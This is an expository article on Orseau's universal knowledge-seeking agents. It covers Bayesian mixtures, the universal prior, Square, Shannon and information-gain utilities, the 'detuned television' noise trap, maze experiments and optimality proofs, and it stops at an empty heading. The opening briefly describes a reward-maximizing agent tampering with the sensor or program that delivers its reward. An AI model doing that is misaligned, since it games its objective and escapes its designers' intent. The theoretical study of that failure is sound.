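# Universal knowledge-seeking agents and their behavior under self-modification

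## Agents that learn an unknown environment

A universal knowledge-seeking agent is a mathematical model of an ideal planner whose only goal is to learn about its environment, with no reward or outside task. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Laurent Orseau, 2011) introduced the model, and *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, 2013) extended it to environments that involve chance. Much of the interest in the model concerns self-modification. A reward-maximizing agent that can tamper with the sensor or program that delivers its reward has a motive to do so, because tampering may yield more reward than the task. Orseau and Mark Ring argued in 2011 that a knowledge-seeking agent has no such motive. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explained that the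 agent cannot add new knowledge to the world, because it would already have any knowledge it added. Whether this holds for an agent that can change its senses, code, memory or goal depends on the agent's exact definition.

### Actions, percepts and histories

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error which behavior brings reward. At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ. For a reward-seeking agent, the percept consists of an observation and a numerical reward rₜ. The history hₜ is the list of all actions and percepts through step t. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and the data packets it sends over a network. Its observations are camera and sensor data, and its reward might come from a human supervisor.

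Two functions describe everything that happens. A policy π(a | h) gives the probability that the agent takes action a after history h. An environment ν(e | h, a) gives the probability of percept e after history h and action a. The probability of a whole history is the product of these terms, taken in turn:

P(hₜ) = π(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | h₁) · ν(e₂ | h₁, a₂) · … · π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) · ν(eₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ)

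The agent draws an action, the environment draws a percept in response, and both draws may depend on the full history of their interaction. This setting is more general than the one used in most practical work on reinforcement learning, which assumes that the latest observation contains everything that matters for the future. Much of the environment may stay hidden, and it may contain traps, which are situations that the agent cannot leave and that permanently limit what it can obtain.

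This setting still makes a strong simplification by placing the agent's computation outside the environment, which can affect it only through percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model. It suits a program that plays chess, but it often fails for a machine in the real world, including when the machine modifies itself, because its processor and memory are physical objects like any others.

### Beliefs and how they change

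The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a countable list of candidates, and the theory assumes that the true environment, μ, is somewhere on the list. Each candidate ν has a weight w(ν | h), the agent's degree of belief in it after history h. The agent's overall prediction is the mixture ξ:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a), summed over all candidates ν

That is, the agent asks every candidate environment how probable the next percept is and averages the answers by weight. When the percept arrives, Bayes' rule adjusts the weights:

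w(ν | h, a, e) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

A candidate gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one.

Suppose an agent has a button and a lamp, and gives weight 1/2 to each of two candidate environments. In candidate A, the lamp always lights when the agent presses the button. In candidate B, it lights with probability 1/2. The mixture therefore gives the lamp a probability of 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4 of lighting after a press. If it lights, the weight of A rises to (1/2 · 1) / (3/4) = 2/3. If it stays dark, the weight of A drops to zero, because a single wrong prediction rules out a deterministic candidate. A press can lower the weight of B but not eliminate it, because B gives both outcomes a positive probability.

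Information theory supplies two measures for such changes. The entropy of a probability distribution p measures how uncertain it is:

Ent(p) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

The formula averages the "surprise" of each outcome, counted in bits. With weights of 1/2 and 1/2 on A and B, the entropy is exactly 1 bit. After the lamp lights once the weights are 2/3 and 1/3 and the entropy is about 0.92 bits; after a dark lamp it is 0. Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL divergence) measures how far one distribution P lies from another, Q:

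KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence of P from Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the outcome's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q agree. For the first press of the button, the divergence of candidate A from the mixture is log₂(1 / (3/4)), or about 0.42 bits. In the reverse order, the divergence of the mixture from A is infinite, because a dark lamp has probability 1/4 under the mixture and zero under A.

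### The universal prior

Something has to fix the weights before the first percept. The usual choice in this literature is the universal prior, which covers every computable environment and sets

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν on some fixed universal computer, a machine that can run any program. An environment with a 10-bit program starts with a weight of 1/1,024. One that needs 20 bits starts with about a millionth. The agent therefore rules out nothing computable in advance and still favors simple explanations. Leike defends the breadth of the class by pointing out that current physical theories are computable, and that no evidence suggests the universe is otherwise.

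When an agent takes no actions and only predicts how a sequence continues, this scheme is Solomonoff induction, which theorists treat as a gold standard for learning. Orseau described the knowledge-seeking agent as halfway between Solomonoff induction and an agent that acts for reward.

The weights depend on the choice of universal computer, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. A poor choice does limited harm to pure prediction, because data keep arriving whatever the starting weights were. But an agent that acts chooses which data it will get, so the harm from poor starting weights can last.

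### Planning ahead

To act, the agent needs a utility function u, which assigns a number to each history. The value of a policy is the utility it can expect from now on:

V(π | hₜ₋₁) = E[ γₜ · u(hₜ) + γₜ₊₁ · u(hₜ₊₁) + … + γₘ · u(hₘ) ]

The expectation E averages over possible futures, weighted by their probability under the policy and the mixture ξ. The discount weights γ set how much each later step counts, and m, which may be infinite, is the last step the agent cares about.

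The agent can find the best policy by working backward from the last step, m, where it would take the action with the highest expected utility. From this it can work out the value of each situation at step m − 1, choose the best action there, and so on back to the present. The calculation alternates between taking a maximum over actions and an average over percepts. With two actions, two percepts and ten steps, the tree of possible sequences has about a million branches. Along each branch the agent accounts for how its own weights would change, so it will accept a loss of utility to find something out if it expects to make up the loss later.

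The discount weights determine how far ahead the agent effectively looks. Its effective horizon is the number of steps that hold all but a small fraction of the remaining weight. If γₖ = 0.99ᵏ, 299 steps hold 95 percent of it, however old the agent is. If γₖ = 1/k², the same share takes about 19 times the agent's current age, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares such growing horizons with those of humans, who generally become less short-sighted with age. The choice of weights affects what an agent can learn, because exploration that takes longer than the horizon brings it no benefit.

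### AIXI, and a change of goal

Decision theory has long had an exact method for maximizing expected reward in a known environment, such as a game of blackjack. Hutter (2002) noted that this method fails when the environment is unknown, as it is for someone driving a car in the real world, and proposed AIXI as a solution. AIXI is the planner just described, with the mixture ξ under the universal prior in place of the unknown environment and with reward as its utility, u(hₖ) = rₖ.

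The rest of the machinery does not refer to reward. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, stress that, in implementation, knowledge-seeking agents differ from the Bayesian reward-seeker only in their utility functions. Suppose the agent with the lamp has a second button that always delivers a reward of 1, that candidates A and B both predict this, and that the lamp gives no reward. If the utility is reward, the agent presses the second button forever. If the utility is instead the fall in the entropy of the agent's weights, the second button is worthless, because no outcome of pressing it can shift the weights, and the agent presses the first button to find out whether A or B is true. The literature has three main versions of such a utility, which can give very different values when the environment is noisy.

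### Why Orseau wanted another agent

One of Orseau's two complaints about AIXI was that its rewards must come from a "teacher", who uses them to define the tasks, so AIXI is not a fully autonomous agent. The journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (Orseau, 2014), adds that this arguably makes AIXI an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent. Somebody also has to choose knowledge as the goal of a knowledge-seeking agent, but only once. After that, the agent can compute its utility from its own history and beliefs, and no one has to keep judging its performance.

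The other complaint was that AIXI can stop exploring too early, although many researchers had assumed that a Bayesian agent has a principled way to balance exploration against using what it knows. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI would in the long run act optimally, at least on average, in every computable environment. The refutation holds for any fixed prior, and for infinite horizons too.

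Leike gives a version of the proof in which the agent has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other action leads into a corridor of steps with no reward, long enough to fill nearly all of the agent's effective horizon, so an agent that enters at step t gets a value of at most 1/t. If a Bayesian agent kept entering the corridor forever, its estimate of its own policy's value would approach zero on late visits, because that estimate converges to the true value.

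The true environment μ is deterministic, so no percept can lower its weight below the starting value w(μ). In μ, the agent could earn 1/2 per step by staying with the safe action. The plan it rates highest must therefore be worth at least w(μ)/2 by its own estimate. This lower bound contradicts the earlier requirement, so the agent enters the corridor only finitely many times.

Suppose a second environment is identical to the first until the agent has given up on the low-reward action, and that action then starts to give a reward of 1. The agent has the same history in both environments, so it behaves the same way. It receives 1/2 per step forever although 1 is available, and it never receives a percept that shows this. Orseau named this the "good enough effect".

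Lattimore and Hutter show that the problem also affects non-Bayesian agents. Their example uses two environments in which the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2. In the first, "down" always gives 0. In the second, "down" gives 0 until the agent has chosen it enough times in a row, and every later "down" gives 1. An agent that never stops trying long runs of "down" keeps losing reward in the first environment, but one that stops will miss the higher reward in the second.

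Orseau's later paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), holds that AIXI's behavior is still the most rational, even where it is suboptimal. This seems right, at least for a reward-seeking agent. AIXI stops because, given its beliefs, it expects another attempt to lose more reward than it gains, and it has no other reason to try again.

The value of that defense depends on the agent's beliefs. Leike describes a "dogmatic prior" that puts most of its weight on environments where any departure from a prescribed policy brings zero reward forever. An AIXI with this prior obeys the policy as long as it expects more than a very small reward from doing so. Because it never departs from the policy, it never sees evidence against this belief. The policy can be any computable one, including a very bad one.

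A knowledge-seeking agent gets no value from an action whose result it already knows, so it has no safe payoff to choose instead of exploring. Orseau said in the interview that "exploration is exploitation" for such an agent.

### Ideals that no computer can run

None of these agents is a practical design. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning no program can produce a series of guesses at its actions that always settles on the right ones. A version that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward is limit computable, but the program that computes it gives no signal when its guesses have settled. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) derives computability bounds for knowledge-seeking agents too.

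Aslanides and colleagues present this whole family of agents as models of rational behavior in general environments and do not claim that they are efficient. These agents are useful to study because an agent with unlimited computation makes no mistakes from lack of computing time. If such an agent neglects part of its environment or tampers with its own sensors, the cause must be its goal, its prior, its horizon or the percepts it happened to receive.

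## Three ways to score knowledge

Knowledge-seeking agents have three main utility functions. Two of them, Square and Shannon, give high scores to percepts that the agent considered improbable. The third, information gain, gives high scores to percepts that make the agent more certain which environment is true. Entropy-seeking agents maximize either Square or Shannon utility, and the information-seeking agent, or KL-KSA, maximizes information gain.

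Suppose an agent has two candidate environments, H₁ and H₂, each with weight 1/2, and can take two actions. Action A returns a percept of 0 or 1. The percept is 1 with probability 0.9 under H₁ and 0.1 under H₂. Action B returns one of four symbols, each with probability 1/4 under both candidates. An agent that wants to learn about its environment should choose A, because A provides some evidence, but not proof, of which candidate is true, and B provides none.

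### Scores for improbable percepts

In the form that Aslanides and colleagues give, the two entropy-seeking utilities depend only on the probability of the history h under the mixture:

Square: u(h) = −ξ(h)

Shannon: u(h) = −log₂ ξ(h)

Here ξ(h) is the probability that the mixture initially assigned to all the percepts in the history, given the agent's actions. The Square utility lies between −1 and 0. The Shannon utility is 0 when the agent was certain of the history, and it has no upper limit.

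The Shannon score of a history is the total surprise of its percepts, in bits, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Suppose A returns 1 twice. The first 1 has probability 0.5 under the mixture. Seeing it raises the weight of H₁ to 0.9, so the second 1 has probability 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. The surprises are 1 bit and 0.29 bits, so the history scores 1.29 bits.

Square scores do not add up in this way. The whole history scores −0.5 · 0.82 = −0.41, while its two percepts individually score −0.5 and −0.82. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis about a browser-based implementation of these agents, uses the single-percept version of both utilities. The two versions give the same ranking of actions when the agent looks only one step ahead.

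The names come from the expected scores. Averaged over percepts, with each percept weighted by its probability under the mixture, the scores for a single step are:

Expected Square utility = −Σ ξ(e)²

Expected Shannon utility = −Σ ξ(e) · log₂ ξ(e) = Ent(ξ)

The sum of squares is the probability that two independent draws give the same percept, so a Square agent looks for actions whose results rarely repeat. The Shannon formula gives the ordinary entropy of the next percept.

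In the example, the mixture gives each result of A a probability of 1/2 and each result of B a probability of 1/4. The expected Square utility is −(0.5² + 0.5²) = −0.5 for A and −4 · 0.25² = −0.25 for B. The expected Shannon utility is 1 bit for A and 2 bits for B, so both agents choose B, rolling the die.

Square and Shannon agents sometimes disagree because they treat very rare percepts differently. A percept with probability one in a thousand scores about 10 bits on the Shannon scale, and one with probability one in a million scores about 20. On the Square scale, both score almost 0.

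Suppose one action has two equally likely results, while another has one result with probability 0.72 and 28 others with probability 0.01 each. The Square agent prefers the first action, which it scores at −0.50, compared with −0.52 for the second. The Shannon agent prefers the second, which it scores at 2.2 bits, compared with 1 bit for the first.

### Surprise in a world without noise

The entropy-seeking utilities make good sense if every candidate environment is deterministic, although they seem badly designed when they lead an agent to prefer a die to an experiment. In the deterministic case, each candidate gives every percept a probability of either 0 or 1, so ξ(e) is the total weight of the candidates that predict e. Observing e eliminates all the others, whose total weight was 1 − ξ(e).

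The Square score of the percept, −ξ(e), equals this eliminated weight minus 1, so an agent that maximizes it tries to rule out as much as possible of what it thought might be true. Similarly, the Shannon score is the number of times each surviving candidate's weight doubles as it grows by a factor of 1/ξ(e).

In such a world, a percept can be surprising only if the agent was ignorant. If every candidate with nonzero weight predicts the same percept, that percept has probability 1 and its surprise is zero.

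The conflict in the example disappears when the noise is removed. Suppose A always returns 1 under H₁ and 0 under H₂, while B always returns the same symbol under both. A then has an entropy of 1 bit and immediately reveals which hypothesis is true, while B has an entropy of 0. The Square scores are −0.5 for A and −1 for B. Every knowledge-seeking agent therefore chooses A.

When the candidates are random, a percept can be surprising because of noise as well as because the agent knows little. Aslanides separates these two sources in the formula for the mixture, ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e), where the weights w(ν) express the agent's uncertainty about which candidate is true and the probabilities ν(e) express the noise within each candidate. Either factor can make ξ(e) low. The Square and Shannon utilities depend only on ξ(e), so they give equally improbable percepts the same score, whether the cause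 is the agent's ignorance or the environment's randomness.

### Scores for changes in belief

Information gain avoids this confusion because it depends on the weights. It is the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs when a percept arrives:

IG(e) = Ent(w(· | h)) − Ent(w(· | h, a, e))

The agent in the example starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which candidate is true. If it takes action A, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, whichever percept arrives, and their entropy is 0.469 bits, a gain of 0.531 bits. If it takes action B, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by 0.25/0.25, so the weights stay the same and the gain is 0. KL-KSA therefore chooses A.

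To plan, the agent needs the expected gain before it knows which percept will arrive. This expectation has another form, which explains the "KL" in the agent's name. The formulas in the derivation omit the history and the action because both stay fixed.

First, write out both entropies and average over percepts:

E[IG] = Σₑ ξ(e) · Σᵥ [ w(ν | e) · log₂ w(ν | e) − w(ν) · log₂ w(ν) ]

Next, use Bayes' rule in the form ξ(e) · w(ν | e) = w(ν) · ν(e). This replaces the updated weight in front of the first logarithm. The second logarithm does not depend on e, so averaging it over ξ(e) or over ν(e) gives the same result. Both terms now share the same factors:

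E[IG] = Σᵥ w(ν) · Σₑ ν(e) · [ log₂ w(ν | e) − log₂ w(ν) ]

Finally, the difference of the logarithms is the logarithm of the ratio w(ν | e) / w(ν), which by Bayes' rule equals ν(e) / ξ(e):

E[IG] = Σᵥ w(ν) · Σₑ ν(e) · log₂ (ν(e) / ξ(e)) = Σᵥ w(ν) · KL(ν, ξ)

The expected information gain is therefore the average divergence of the candidates from the mixture, weighted by the agent's belief in each. An action is informative to the extent that the candidates' predictions differ from their weighted average. The expected gain is never negative, because no divergence is negative.

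For action A, the divergence of H₁ from the mixture is 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.531 bits. H₂ has the same divergence by symmetry, so the average is also 0.531 bits. For action B, both candidates match the mixture, so the divergence is 0.

The divergence form also works where the entropy form fails. With infinitely many candidates, the agent's beliefs can have infinite entropy, and the difference between two infinite entropies is undefined. The expected divergence for a single step is still finite as long as the number of possible percepts is finite.

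### Repeating the experiment

The expected gain is never negative, but a particular percept can leave the agent less certain. Suppose A has returned 1, so that H₁ has a weight of 0.9, and the agent takes A again. With probability 0.82 it receives another 1, the weight of H₁ rises to 0.988, and the agent gains 0.374 bits. With probability 0.18 it receives a 0, which cancels the first result. The weights return to 1/2 each, and the agent loses 0.531 bits. The expected gain is 0.82 · 0.374 − 0.18 · 0.531, or 0.211 bits.

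Scoring an informative contradiction as a loss may seem odd for a knowledge-seeking agent. A second method avoids this by measuring how far the agent's new beliefs diverge from its old ones. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), which compares several proposals for intrinsic motivation in one framework, describes the gain this way. By this measure, the contradictory 0 is worth 0.737 bits and the confirming 1 only 0.096 bits.

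The two ways of counting give different values for each percept but the same average, 0.211 bits, so an agent that maximizes expected utility will act the same way under either. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* also traces seeking information about the environment back to Storck and colleagues in 1995, well before Orseau's agents.

Expected gain can also be split into two entropies. Separating the logarithm in the divergence formula gives:

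E[IG] = Ent(ξ) − Σᵥ w(ν) · Ent(ν)

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the next percept. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the agent knew which candidate was true. This remainder is noise that learning cannot remove.

| Action | Entropy of the mixture | Average noise | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first time | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
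| A, second time | 0.680 bits | 0.469 bits | 0.211 bits |
| B, at any time | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

A Shannon agent chooses the action with the greatest mixture entropy, and KL-KSA chooses the one with the greatest expected gain. If every candidate is deterministic, the average noise is zero and the two quantities are equal. Each policy then has the same value for a Shannon agent as for KL-KSA, provided they use the same discount weights.

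Even without noise, Square's goal differs slightly from maximizing expected information gain. In the earlier case with 28 rare results, if the candidates are deterministic, the uneven split yields an expected 2.2 bits of information and the even split yields 1 bit. The Square agent chooses the even split and gives up more than half of the expected information it could have gained.

### The detuned television

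In the 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau conceded that the first knowledge-seeking agent works only in deterministic environments, because it may mistake noise for information and become addicted to it. Such an agent might watch static on a detuned television forever. Orseau said this could be seen as a form of self-delusion.

The attraction lasts because noise does not run out. In the example, the agent can never gain more than 1 bit about which candidate is true, since it started with only 1 bit of uncertainty. But action B gives a Shannon agent 2 bits every time. Over ten steps, B is worth 20 bits, while A is worth less than 8, and much of that is noise too. A longer horizon widens this gap, so planning further ahead does not turn the agent away from the die.

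A Shannon agent can eventually choose even a weak source of noise over an informative action. If the die is replaced with a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.8 under both candidates, the coin's entropy is 0.722 bits. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore starts with A, which offers 1 bit. After one result, A offers only 0.680 bits, so the agent switches to the coin, even though it could still learn something from A and will learn nothing from the coin.

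Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter show that KL-KSA does not count noise as information, but the agent may still explore a noisy source at first. It ignores the die in the example only because both candidates already agree that the die is fair.

Suppose instead that the agent gives a weight of 0.9 to a fair die and 0.1 to a die that always shows the first symbol. The first roll is now worth about 0.18 bits. If another symbol comes up, the agent rules out the second die and further rolls are worth nothing. An agent with the universal prior has to watch the television for a while before it learns that there is little to learn, because it has many more such candidates to rule out, including programs that reproduce everything shown so far and then continue in some definite way.

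In the same interview, Orseau thought that the new agent might also behave better in deterministic environments. It would apparently not stay too long with one source of information, and might explore elsewhere before coming back. Given the split into two entropies, KL-KSA without noise differs from a Shannon agent only if their discounting or horizons differ, so any other improvement must be over the Square version.

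### Probabilities that add up to less than one

Entropy-seeking agents can also go wrong even without noisy percepts, because the class of environments behind the universal prior includes programs that may stop producing output. For such a program, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the chance that no percept comes. Leike and Hutter show that an entropy-seeking agent can mistake this missing probability for something worth knowing.

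In their example, an agent that cares only about the next percept has two actions, α and β, and two candidate environments, each with weight 1/2. After α, the first environment returns 0 and the second returns 1, each with probability 0.1, and otherwise the environment ends. After β, both return 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise end. Only α can distinguish the candidates, because a percept after α shows which one is true, while a percept after β is always 0.

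The unnormalized mixture assigns a probability of 0.05 to each of the two percepts after α, so the entropy formula gives 2 · 0.05 · log₂(1/0.05), or 0.432 bits. After β, the percept 0 has a probability of 0.5, so the formula gives 0.5 · log₂(1/0.5) = 0.5 bits. The agent therefore chooses β and learns nothing about which candidate is true.

The remedy is to normalize the mixture by dividing each percept's probability by the total for all percepts at that step. The two percepts after α then each have probability 1/2, so their entropy is 1 bit. The percept after β has probability 1 and an entropy of 0, so the agent chooses α.

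Leike and Hutter build this correction into their definition of the entropy-seeking agent. It has little downside, since the normalized form of Solomonoff's prior predicts just as well and stays limit computable. In this example, information gain ranks α and β correctly without the correction. The belief-weighted divergence, computed from the same unnormalized numbers, is 0.1 bits for α and 0 for β.

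### Experiments in a small maze

The 2013 paper by Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter included toy experiments in which KL-KSA behaved as they expected. Aslanides developed the AIXIjs software for the 2016 thesis and used it again with colleagues in their 2017 survey. It provided a fuller comparison of these agents, which was the first empirical one according to the thesis. The tests were small and used a short list of candidates or a purpose-built model instead of the universal prior.

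The environment is a maze on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. The agent starts in the top left corner, and at each step it moves to a neighboring tile or stands still. It observes only which of the four adjacent tiles are walls. One tile holds a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent is on it. An empty tile gives a reward of -1. The dispenser looks like an empty tile, so the agent can identify it only by the reward it receives. The knowledge-seeking agents treat this reward as one more piece of data.

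The agents cannot do the full planning calculation, so they approximate it with Monte Carlo tree search. The planner simulates possible futures, updates the agent's beliefs along each one, and runs more simulations of actions that look promising. It simulated 600 futures for each decision and looked six steps ahead, with a discount factor of 0.99. The results are averages over 50 runs.

The experiments used two models of the maze. In the location model, the agent knows the whole layout and the payout probability, and it knows that there is exactly one dispenser. It has up to 100 candidates, one for each place where the dispenser could be, and gives them equal weights at the start. The first payout eliminates every candidate but one.

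In the tile model, the agent does not know the layout, the number of dispensers, or how often they give reward. It keeps a separate estimate for each tile, based on counts of what it has observed there. Finding a dispenser on one tile does not change its estimates for the others, so the agent still has much to learn.

Aslanides tested the detuned television in a maze by placing a noise source next to the starting tile. The source produced random percepts from an alphabet so large that each percept was less probable than anything the agent expected to find by exploring. The Square and Shannon agents stayed with the noise instead of exploring the maze, while KL-KSA explored normally.

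The result confirms that the approximate agents behave as the formulas predict in a maze designed to produce this failure. It does not test whether KL-KSA can recognize noise. Watching the noise source did not change the agent's beliefs, so its model already treated the percepts there as uninformative.

The ordinary maze contains a milder version of the same trap. The thesis gives the percentage of reachable tiles that each agent had visited by step 200, with one standard deviation:

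| Agent | Location model | Tile model |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

In the location model, all three agents explore purposefully only until they find the dispenser. From then on they know everything about the maze except whether the next payout will come. A payout with probability 0.75 has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and every other percept has an entropy of 0. The Square and Shannon agents therefore stay on the dispenser permanently.

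KL-KSA has nothing left to learn at that point. All its actions have zero value, and it breaks ties at random, so it wanders through the maze. Some of its lead in this model comes from that random walk rather than from better exploration. The large standard deviations reflect luck, because an agent that finds the dispenser early loses its reason to explore while much of the maze is still unvisited.

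The tile model gives a clearer comparison, since the agents still have something to learn after they find the dispenser. On average, KL-KSA had explored more than 90 percent of the maze after 100 steps. Aslanides and colleagues illustrate its behavior with a slower run, in which the agent found the dispenser early, ignored the reward and kept exploring. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90 percent of the maze. It was still learning from tiles it had already visited, because each visit made its estimates for them a little more precise.

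For this model, calculating the exact entropy of the agent's beliefs about the whole maze required too much computation, so the software used a substitute based on each tile's estimated probability of being a dispenser. KL-KSA's strong result was therefore obtained with an approximation of information gain.

### Planning with an unbounded score

In the tile model, the Shannon agent did worse at exploring than the Square agent by about 14 percentage points, even though Shannon's expected score equals the expected information gain when there is no noise. Aslanides found this counterintuitive and suspected that the planner was the cause.

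When the planner decides which action a to simulate next after history h, it chooses the one with the highest value of

V̂(h, a) / (m · (β − α)) + C · √( log T(h) / T(h, a) )

V̂ is the estimated value of the action so far, and m is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. T counts how often the planner has simulated each situation or action, and C is a constant. The second term is a bonus for actions the planner has rarely tried. The first term is on a comparable scale only if α and β are the lowest and highest utilities possible in a step.

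Square utilities always lie between −1 and 0. For KL-KSA, Aslanides and colleagues use a range from 0 to the entropy of the initial beliefs. The lower limit is not strictly correct, because a percept can make the agent less certain, as the contradictory second result of action A did. But the loss cannot exceed the initial entropy, so the range is still finite.

Shannon utilities have no upper limit, because a percept can be arbitrarily improbable, so the programmer has to choose β. If β is too low, the estimated value dominates the bonus, and the planner concentrates on whatever rare percept has given it a very high score. If β is too high, the estimated value has almost no effect, and the planner spreads its simulations over good and bad actions alike.

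The tile model makes rare percepts hard to avoid. After v visits to an empty tile, the agent still assigns a probability of up to 1/(v + 2) to a payout there. Each visit lowers this probability but makes a payout more surprising. Aslanides argues that the Shannon agent therefore tends to pursue outcomes whose probability is approaching zero.

The growing surprise cannot be the whole explanation, because an exact planner would assign the tile less value as visits accumulate. If the probability of a payout is at its upper limit, it is 1/10 after 8 visits, so a payout carries 3.3 bits of surprise and contributes 0.33 bits to the expected score. After 98 visits, the probability is 1/100, the surprise is 6.6 bits, and the contribution is 0.07 bits. The weakness comes from combining an unbounded utility with a planner that must assume a bound and estimate averages from 600 samples.

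To score a simulated percept by information gain, the planner must compute the entropy over all candidates, so in the worst case planning time grows with the square of their number. *QKSA* (2023), which proposes a Quantum Knowledge Seeking Agent, traces the uncomputability of the universal agents to their reliance on algorithmic information theory, the study of shortest programs.

In the location model, the dispenser is the only source of both noise and reward, so an entropy-seeking agent that settles there collects reward without seeking it. In his thesis, Aslanides found that the Square and Shannon agents earned more on average than the Bayesian reward-seeker with the same model, prior and planner settings. With exact planning, the reward-seeker should earn at least as much in expectation under their shared beliefs, and the result remains unexplained.

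Raising the simulation budget from 600 to 2,000 gave a similar result. A programming error also seemed unlikely, because the agents' code differed only in the line that defines the utility. Aslanides left the question open. Until someone answers it, small differences between agents in these experiments are weak evidence about their utilities.

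## What is proved about their exploration

The maze experiments tested approximate agents with small models. The theorems about knowledge-seeking agents apply to exact planners with unlimited computation and describe what such an agent has learned after a very long time.

In 2011, Orseau proved that the entropy-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the value of its behavior converges to the best achievable value:

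V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1

Here π is the agent's policy and V* is the value of the best policy from the same history. The comparison is informative only if the percepts come from the true environment μ, because under its own mixture the agent follows the best policy at every step by definition.

The theorem holds for a class of horizon functions, and Orseau kept this restriction in the 2014 journal version. Leike and Hutter restate the theorem for agents with a finite horizon and say it covers all deterministic computable environments. They credit the 2013 paper with the same result for KL-KSA, which is equivalent to a Shannon agent in these environments if both discount in the same way.

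Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter also proved that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. They define the agent for any countable list of candidate environments and focus on the universal prior over all computable environments, including noisy ones.

### Why untaken actions are harder

Leike proves that when an ordinary Bayesian agent follows any policy, good or bad, the value its mixture predicts for that policy converges to the true value. The result does not extend to what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

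The agent with the lamp shows how large the gap can be. Suppose candidate A is true, so the lamp always lights when the agent presses the first button. A reward-seeker presses the second button, which always pays 1, and predicts the payment perfectly. After a million presses, it still gives A and B a weight of 1/2 each and believes that pressing the first button would light the lamp with probability 3/4, because the second button pays the same under both candidates.

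An agent that can predict the results of actions it hasn't taken could plan well for a new goal, at least as far ahead as its predictions reach, but one that has learned only the results of the actions it usually takes might have to start exploring again.

### A limited number of surprises

The proof begins with a limit on how wrong a Bayesian agent can be in total. The mixture is a weighted sum that includes μ, so it gives any sequence of percepts at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it:

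ξ(e₁…eₜ) ≥ w(μ) · μ(e₁…eₜ)

Dividing by ξ and w(μ) and taking logarithms gives log₂(μ/ξ) ≤ −log₂ w(μ). The left side is a sum of one term per step, because the probability of a sequence is a product. Averaging over percepts drawn from μ turns each term into the expected divergence of the truth from the agent's prediction:

Σₖ E[ KL(μ, ξ) at step k ] ≤ −log₂ w(μ)

Under the universal prior, the right side is K(μ), the length of the shortest program for the true environment. If μ has a starting weight of 2⁻²⁰, the agent has at most 20 bits to learn over its lifetime. The terms are never negative and their sum is finite, so they tend to zero.

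In a deterministic environment, the limit applies to every history, not just on average. Each time the agent gives the actual percept a probability of 1/2 or less, it uses at least one of its 20 bits, so this can happen at most 20 times. It can give the actual percept a probability of 0.9 or less at most 131 times.

But the same limit applies to an agent that never moves. Such an agent may use none of its 20 bits and remain ignorant of almost everything. A proof that a knowledge-seeking agent explores also has to use the agent's goal.

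### From few surprises to good predictions

The argument is easiest to follow for a Shannon agent in a deterministic environment. Suppose the agent uses geometric discounting, which gives it a fixed effective horizon and no reason to abandon its plan. Let W be the total starting weight of the candidates that agree with the history so far. New percepts never raise W, and W never falls below w(μ), so it approaches a limit.

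Once W is within 0.1 percent of that limit, all future percepts together can refute at most 0.1 percent of the agent's remaining belief. The agent therefore assigns a probability of at least 0.999 to the sequence of percepts it will receive. As this probability approaches 1, the entropy of the percepts within the effective horizon approaches zero, and so does the expected score of the agent's plan.

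The agent chose this plan because no other had a higher expected score. Every alternative must therefore also have an expected score near zero, including plans the agent has never tried. When a plan has almost no entropy, the agent can predict its results with near certainty.

This certainty could still be mistaken. Suppose the agent is almost sure that an untried lever does nothing, while μ, which still has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, predicts a flash. The entropy of the two outcomes is then at least 0.00002 bits, whereas an action with a known result is worth zero. When the value of the best plan falls below 0.00002 bits, the agent can no longer believe that the lever does nothing, so it must give the flash a probability close to 1.

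Strong asymptotic optimality follows from the same argument. In the long run, even a policy designed with knowledge of μ could lead to almost nothing within the horizon that would surprise the agent. The best achievable value and the agent's own value both approach zero, so their difference does too.

### Why the horizon matters

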